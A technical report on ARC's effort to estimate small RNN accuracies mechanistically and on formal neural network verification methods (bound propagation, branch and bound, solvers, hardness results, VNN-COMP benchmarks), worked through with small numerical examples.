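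ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the error over many noisy versions. The method roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that the method counts as full understanding under surprise accounting, so it claims only to understand this network more or less fully. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

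### The network with 432 parameters

The next network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and finds the right position 95.3% of the time. Each neuron is either on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives 160 on-or-off states and up to about 10⁴⁸ patterns. Checking every region is infeasible, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions, as an interpretability researcher would in a larger model.

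It found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that take almost no input from the others. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, they change as follows when the network reads a number x:

new n₂ = n₂ + n₄

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum, since their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. When a new number x exceeds the old maximum, neuron 2 stores the old maximum and neuron 4 stores the difference. Bollig's first network finds the larger of two numbers in the same way.

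Three more neurons use these two:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 holds the distance from x up to the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before x, because neuron 2 lags one step behind. Neuron 1 ignores the number two places before x. With the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, they behave like this:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
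|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 0.3 because 0.9 is 0.3 below the maximum. Neuron 1, which ignores 1.2, is 0. Leaving out 1.2 changes the maximum, so 1.2 must be the largest number, and the new maximum, 0.9, is the second-largest. ARC calls these values leave-one-out maximums. It built a network by hand that computes all ten and is right 99% of the time.

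ARC gives three reasons why the account stops there. First, most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, while the five decoded ones have few strong connections. Second, ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in its hand-built version. The hand-built version needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot be a noisy copy of it. Third, rounding the weights introduces errors that ARC has not accounted for, and these matter more for the more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC knows what several neurons do but cannot use this to estimate the 95.3% well.

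Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little computation. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that is as accurate with the same amount of computation, averaged over noisy versions of the network. It supplies five more networks of the same design on which a good method should also work. For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, ARC says it would consider matching sampling a major research breakthrough.

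### Later attempts

Several readers took up the problem. One found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a simple formula involving the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variation, though closer to 95% in some cases. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and had not examined ten of the neurons.

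Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron seriously damaged the network's performance, which makes it less likely that a small circuit explains most of its behavior. In Keane's account, the memory moves along a spiral as the network reads the numbers, and the output weights translate the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

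Much of this rested on patterns Keane had observed by running the network, but for a mechanistic estimate those patterns have to be deduced from the weights. Keane then found that after a large input, the neurons switch on and off in a fairly stable order. Once that order is fixed, the remaining steps reduce to a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. Keane thought this was close to an estimate of the accuracy.

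A reader made a stronger claim in the comments on a post by Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director. The reader reported a tool that computes the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure obtained by sampling. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason for caution, because sampling error would normally show up by the sixth decimal place unless the sample contained many billions of sequences. The figures would match exactly if the tool had sorted the mistakes in that same sample by cause, but that would not be a mechanistic estimate. The reader also did not compare the computation the tool needs with the computation sampling needs, which is the point of the challenge.

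As of early December 2026, no published method appears to meet the challenge. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), Hilton still described the AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted. In a reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that explaining them "would be a huge milestone" and that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". Christiano was presumably referring to the general, automatic methods that ARC wants, since ARC's hand analysis of the 10-parameter network still holds.

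### Whether the standard is too strict

An obvious objection is that people can understand something well without meeting ARC's standard. A programmer who writes a chess engine knows how it works but cannot deduce how often it will beat a rival. If ARC's standard implies that the programmer does not understand the engine, ARC is using "understand" in an unusual sense. By the standard Nanda and colleagues applied to modular addition, decoding the five neurons is real progress, and Keane's account comes close to an explanation.

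ARC accepts part of this. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The explanations it seeks are inputs to an algorithm, and may be as large and unreadable as the network. One reader of Christiano's post asked what use such an explanation of a chess program would be. Christiano answered that it should predict the program's chances of winning from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. If the program stopped trying to win in some situations, the predicted chances would fall there. The explanation would not mention trying, or teach anyone the rules of chess. Christiano conjectures that producing such an explanation for a hand-written engine would not be much harder than designing the engine.

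ARC insists on detailed explanations because it wants to use them to estimate how often a network does something very rare and very bad. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. An explanation that covers 95% of a network's behaviour may miss such an event entirely. For this reason, Christiano rejected another reader's suggestion that researchers could drop unnecessary detail as they move to larger models.

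The standard is more lenient than proof in one respect. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, even accidental ones, which ARC considers unworkable for large networks. A mechanistic estimate may assume that there are no accidental interactions until someone finds one. ARC compares this to estimating that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved it, but it is the sensible estimate until someone points out a pattern. ARC used this kind of assumption to estimate the accuracy of the 8,320-parameter transformer from Gross and colleagues, and its estimate was much closer to the true figure than the proved bounds are. That network is 19 times the size of the one on which ARC failed, so parameter count alone does not determine the difficulty.

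The objection is therefore stronger against ARC's vocabulary than against its goal. A rough understanding of how a network works requires much less than a mechanistic estimate, but it is not enough for someone who needs the probability of a rare failure. It is less clear that the goal is attainable. The failure on 432 parameters could mean that researchers have not yet found the right method, or that some trained networks have no explanation that takes less computation than running them. The ARC researcher quoted earlier concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's learned structure to improve an estimate, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. If ARC's approach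 is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

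## The case that small networks can be verified, and how it is done

Verification requires much less than the explanations ARC is looking for. A verifier tries to prove one precisely stated property by arithmetic on the weights and the permitted inputs, without working out what any neuron is for.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

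z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Someone who studied the formulas might notice that y always equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it cannot be more than 2. This interpretation of the network would be enough to prove the claim. A verifier can also find the bound of 2, but it uses a different method.

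### Bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, tracks a range for each neuron, as in the earlier example from Bollig. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is far too high, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 for the same input.

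A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the lowest such line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound has dropped from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels out, which cannot happen when each neuron is just a range.

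In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into CROWN, a method for deep networks. It starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with a line, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses a line above the ReLU if the weight is positive and a line below if the weight is negative. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh. It bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

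When z can take either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on h. In the example, setting α to 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while setting it to 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The best slopes vary from problem to problem, so *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradients to search for them, much as training searches for weights. This version is known as α-CROWN. The bound remains valid for any slope between 0 and 1, although a poor choice makes it looser.

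### Branch and bound

Better slopes cannot bring the upper bound of 3 below 2.5. To tighten it further, the verifier can split the problem at the point where a ReLU bends. If z₁ is negative, h₁ is exactly 0, and if z₁ is positive, h₁ is exactly z₁, so neither case needs an approximation for that neuron.

When z₁ is negative, y equals h₂, which is at most 2. When z₁ is positive, the line for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits that case again:

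| Case | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

The three cases cover every permitted input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The inputs 1 and 1 give exactly 2, so no smaller upper bound is possible.

This procedure is branch and bound. It is complete for ReLU networks because no approximation remains once the verifier has split every ReLU that could go either way. However, each case also comes with a condition, such as z₁ ≥ 0, which plain bound propagation cannot use. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y in the second and third cases. Since h₂ is never negative, y ≥ z₁, but over the whole square of inputs z₁ can be as low as −2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by subtracting a multiple of z₁. Where z₁ is positive, the subtraction can only lower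 the expression, so for any β ≥ 0

y ≥ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)z₁

The bound is −2 when β is 0 and rises to the correct value, 0, when β is 1. The verifier can search for β and the slopes together and handle many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. This made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that solve a separate linear program for each case.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for control problems, which usually have few inputs. One rule is to split the input that contributes most to the current bound. In the example the bound is x₁ + 2, so the verifier halves the range of x₁, which lowers the bound to 2.67. Further splits would prove the 2.5 bound, but they would never reach exactly 2, because a small square of side δ in the corner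 where both inputs are 1 always contains points on both sides of the bend in h₂, and its bound is 2 + δ/2.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines these steps. It first searches for a counterexample, since finding one would rule out a proof. If it finds none, it tries a single round of bound propagation, and then it splits the problem into cases until it has an answer or runs out of time or memory. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the adjustable slopes take up more memory during branch and bound than the network's weights do.

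### Solvers and reachable sets

Some verifiers turn the question into constraints that describe the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the property, here y > 2.5. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle this mixture of logic and arithmetic. If each ReLU is encoded directly as "if z ≥ 0 then z, else 0", the solver may go through every combination of the ReLUs' two cases.

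*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that puts off this choice. The solver lets h = ReLU(z) be false temporarily, repairs it by adjusting the variables, and splits a ReLU into cases only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the ranges of other neurons. In networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting about 10% of them was often enough to settle the rest. If a contradiction stems from the fifth of eight splits, the solver immediately undoes the last three.

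Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a switch, a, which must be 0 or 1. For the neurons in the example, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

If a is 1, they force h to equal z, and if a is 0, they force h to be 0. The solver starts with an easier problem in which a can take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, h is then largest at a = (z + 2)/4, where h = z/2 + 1. This is the same line as before, so the first bound on y is again 3, and the solver must also branch.

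The 2s in the constraints limit the size of z. Any larger number would also be correct but would give looser bounds. With 100, the line becomes z/2 + 50 and the first bound on y becomes 101. This is why α,β-CROWN computes tight ranges by bound propagation before passing a small network to a mixed-integer solver, as its developers explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

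Another family of verifiers computes the set of values that each layer can reach. In the example, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners at 2 and −2 on each axis. The ReLUs map this diamond to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. Interval bounds replace the triangle with a square, and the earlier bound of 4 came from the square's corner at (2, 2).

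Exact sets break into more and more pieces in deeper networks, so verifiers often enclose them in simpler shapes. One such shape is the zonotope, which consists of a centre plus a sum of independent terms, each a fixed amount times some ε between −1 and 1. If the inputs are ε₁ and ε₂, each ReLU contributes a new term to cover the approximation error:

h₁ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₃/2

h₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₄/2

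The sum is 1 + ε₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's, but the lower bound is worse because a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. Kaulen and colleagues describe tools that use zonotopes, including CORA and PyRAT, and tools that use star sets, including nnenum and NNV. Star sets can be exact because they also include linear constraints.

### Why the cost grows

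All of these methods are limited by the number of cases they may have to check. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative over the permitted region, and n undecided ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases. The example needed three of a possible four. Bollig notes that verifying a purely linear network reduces to linear programming, which computers do efficiently. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) extends this to networks with a limited number of ReLUs. For any fixed limit, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. This is the best theoretical support for the view that small networks can be verified, provided "small" refers to the number of ReLUs.

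Without such a limit, finding a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues argued in the Reluplex paper. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they turned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x computes "not x", and

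1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 if none is. For n clauses, these outputs add up to n only if every clause holds. A fast way to decide whether the sum can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think impossible.

The network's inputs are real numbers, however, and an input of 0.5 could make both a variable and its opposite count as true. Sälzer and Lange found that the original proof did not properly rule this out, and that its argument that counterexamples are easy to check also had a gap. They repaired both, so the result still holds. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

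Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, includes a simple example with one hidden layer. Imagine dividing a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Give each person an input between 0 and 1, and give each pair of rivals i and j two neurons:

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The network's largest output is the largest number of rival pairs that any division can separate. For three people who are all rivals, that number is 2. Computing it for large groups is a classic hard problem called Max-Cut, so finding the network's exact maximum output is just as hard.

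A network with few inputs is easier to verify. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, which a computer can easily check. In general, the number of regions can grow roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ − 1 the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For a small image with 784 pixels, there can be far too many regions to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

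### The relaxation barrier

Tighter bounds would mean fewer splits, but treating each ReLU separately limits how tight the bounds can be. Given only that z lies between l and u, the best possible description of h is the triangle enclosed by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the inputs 1 and 0 make both z₁ and z₂ equal to 1. The triangles then allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 each, so no method restricted to these constraints can prove a bound below 3.

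Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such relaxations allow on image classifiers. These bounds only slightly narrowed the wide gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the robustness suggested by attacks. The looseness therefore came mainly from the relaxation itself, not from the shortcuts that fast verifiers take.

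Later methods avoid this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses the neuron's separate inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splitting. Other methods, analysed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), relax several neurons together. For the two neurons here, this would give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 directly.

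These improvements require more computation, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard as verifying it. The simpler relaxations can give loose bounds even for very simple functions. For example, a network needs only one ReLU to compute the larger of two numbers, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that rearranging the network cannot fully solve this problem, because no finite ReLU network computes the larger of two numbers in a form that the triangle relaxation can analyse exactly.

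### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness results show that some networks are hard to verify, but not how common they are. The proofs use untrained networks that encode logic puzzles. Soltanalian proves that verification can remain hard even when the weights are not precisely arranged. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. Soltanalian stresses that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks or rule out fast methods when few ReLUs are undecided.

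The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the property as well as the network. In the example, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, then z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0.1. Both neurons are therefore always on, y is exactly 2x₁, and there is only one case to check. Local robustness is easier to prove than most properties because many neurons cannot change state within a small distance ε of one input. A larger ε leaves more neurons undecided, so a network that is easy to verify at a small ε can be infeasible to verify at a larger one.

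Training can also reduce the number of undecided neurons. Li and colleagues point out that the bounds from bound propagation are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect them. Training can therefore improve the bounds along with the accuracy. It can penalise every neuron whose input range crosses zero, or use the worst output that the bounds allow instead of the network's actual output. If training changed the first neuron in the example to ReLU(z₁ + 2), its input would range from 0 to 4 and it would no longer be undecided.

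This has a drawback, because a neuron that is always on or always off over some region adds no nonlinearity there. If every neuron were decided over all possible inputs, the whole network would be one linear formula. Training for local robustness avoids this by making neurons decided only near each training example, so they can still differ between examples. But *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, notes that training for robustness consistently lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Such training also doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network. The case for verification is therefore strongest when the same people train the network and choose the property to verify.

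### Attention and softmax

Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks of similar size, partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For two numbers p and q between −1 and 1, the standard linear lower bounds on the product are

pq ≥ p + q − 1 and pq ≥ −p − q − 1

If p and q both equal the input x, their product is x², which is never negative. But at x = 0, both bounds allow it to be −1.

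Softmax causes a similar loss. It turns an attention head's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose there are two positions with scores between −1 and 1. Each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If the head copies the value 1 from both positions, its output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds the two weights separately can prove only that the output lies between 0.24 and 1.76.

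Splitting also works less well for curved functions, which never become exactly linear as a ReLU does after one split. The best straight line above x² over an interval of width w is too high by up to w²/4, so halving the interval cuts the maximum error to a quarter without removing it. Current tools do accept networks with curved functions. Kaulen and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support, but PyRAT's developers promise a definite answer, given enough time, only for ReLU networks.

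### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and the rounding can defeat a proof even for a network with one hidden neuron:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For x between 0.5 and 1, y equals x, so it is easy to prove that y is at least 0.5. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back down to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but the property is false for the program that runs, even though the network has only one ReLU. Trained networks rarely have such large constants, but somebody could add them deliberately, and *No Soundness in the Real World* warns about this kind of attack.

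The verifier's own calculations can go wrong in the same way. Exact fractions would prevent this, but Katz and colleagues found them too slow and used floating-point numbers in Reluplex. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed the equations if it exceeded one in a million, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic. Verifiers usually achieve this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

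Careful rounding inside the verifier makes the proof about real numbers reliable, but it does not account for rounding in the deployed network. To cover that, the verifier has to model the deployed arithmetic, including the order of the additions, which can vary between chips. The problem is worse for controllers that use very low-precision numbers to save memory or power. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes a "dead zone" in which rounding prevents the controller from detecting small deviations, so the system may never settle at its target even if a proof for real numbers shows that it will.

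## What verifiers have proved, and on networks of what size

Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice.

Katz and colleagues introduced this test case along with Reluplex and wrote ten properties for it. One requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

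According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2026, the verifiers α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck could each settle all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck needed less than six seconds for nearly all of them. Better hardware probably explains part of the improvement, since all three ran on machines with a graphics processor, but nnenum settled all 186 in 2025 without one.

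A verifier settles a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Many of these problems are now fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 92 of the 186.

### Two years of competition

ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual contest whose organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with hundreds of problems allows only a minute or two for each.

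The 2025 contest had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half the teams voted to include. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 2,575 of about 2,700 regular problems. The 2026 contest, held in Lisbon in July, had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was close behind with 3,108.

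These totals depend heavily on which problems the organisers include. Almost a third of the regular problems in 2026 came from one benchmark with 4,000-parameter networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative, so the table gives the share of each benchmark's problems that α,β-CROWN settled each year, along with the average time limit per problem in 2026.

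| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 100% | 100% |
| Cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 s | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| TLL (artificial test networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 100% | 100% |
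| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 85% | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 min | 95.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% | 88.5% |
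| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 100% | 100% |

The problems were not exactly the same in both years, so a change in results does not necessarily mean that the verifier got better or worse. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 2026 benchmarks, including four of those in the table. This probably made little difference overall, because Vibecheck, which comes from another university, achieved similar results on most of them.

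### Why the parameter count misleads

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG16, which has more parameters than GPT-2 small. It failed on more than a third of the problems on the vision transformers, although they have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16.

Each VGG16 property fixes one image and lets some of its pixels change slightly, in the easiest cases only one pixel. This may leave few neurons undecided, so a proof can be feasible despite the network's 138 million parameters. There were also only 18 such problems, with 20 minutes for each.

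The MetaRoom benchmark uses networks with between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects in a room. The properties concern tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems and proved 93 of the properties. The proofs cover fairly large networks, but they guarantee almost nothing about how those networks behave when a robot carries the camera across the room.

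The proofs for small networks often cover a much wider range of inputs. In the Cersyve benchmark, the property has to hold for every state of a control system within fixed limits. The TLL networks have two inputs, each of which can take any value from −2 to 2, and the verifier has to prove that the output always stays above or below some number. Verifiers can do this even for the largest TLL networks because two inputs leave relatively little space to search and many of the weights are zero.

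Existing verifiers can handle a wide range of input values when a network has few inputs, but only a tiny range when it has many. None of the proofs in the table covers a wide range for a network with thousands of inputs.

Softmax and attention make the transformers harder to verify, but the figure of about 62% also depends on which images the benchmark's proposers kept. They removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple version of CROWN could easily verify. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also removed the images that CROWN could verify. The percentages therefore measure success on harder cases, and a verifier could settle a larger share of ordinary images.

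In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best verifier proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's proposers warn that their selection removed most of the false properties, so the benchmark may not reveal a verifier that wrongly reports properties as true. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

A verifier can also reach a high percentage in the table by finding only counterexamples. The traffic sign networks use weights restricted to +1 and −1, which reduces the computation needed to run them. α,β-CROWN settled 43 of 45 problems in 2025 and 36 in 2026, in every case by finding a change to the image that altered the classification. No verifier proved any property of these networks in either year. Similarly, 127 of the 152 CORA problems that α,β-CROWN settled in 2026 ended in a counterexample. Such results are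 useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a network, but they are evidence only that verifiers are good at finding counterexamples.

### A whole test set

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, ran a larger experiment that didn't rely on selected images. He trained six convolutional image classifiers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, using a method that makes robustness easier to prove. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

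| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

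CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures in ten classes. A change of 2/255 means that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move up or down by as much as 2. α,β-CROWN proved that no such change could alter the first network's answer on 66% of the images. The network classified another 17.5% correctly, but without a proof of robustness. The verifier ran out of time on at most 6.6% of the images, so for most of these unproved ones, about 11% of the total, it must have found a change that does alter the answer.

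Width had no consistent effect. The wider network more than doubled the number of timeouts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The size of the permitted change had a clearer effect. The networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 were much less accurate than those trained for 2/255, misclassifying more than 40% of unaltered images.

α,β-CROWN failed to finish on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. Kaulen then built a 60-problem benchmark for the 2026 contest, deliberately including a large share of slow and unfinished problems. With an average time limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. PyRAT, which had settled every ACAS Xu problem, settled 16.

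### Networks that control machines

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine and chooses an action, which affects the state it reads next. A proof about a single decision may therefore not be enough, and proving something about a long sequence of decisions is harder.

Suppose a car's speed is off by x, and a network with two neurons chooses the correction u:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

next x = x + u/2

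Here u always equals −x, so the error halves at every step. An error that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But a verifier that tracks only ranges finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1 and the next error between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 after ten. The verifier's bounds are correct, but they are too loose to rule out the car going out of control, even though it is settling down.

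Tools for such loops must track how the action depends on the state. Researchers also hold a separate friendly competition for these systems every year, and four tools took part in 2026.

Another approach is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step. In the example, the size of the error is a Lyapunov function because it drops from |x| to |x|/2 at each step. If the verifier can prove this drop for every state, it only has to consider one step, because the same argument applies to all later steps.

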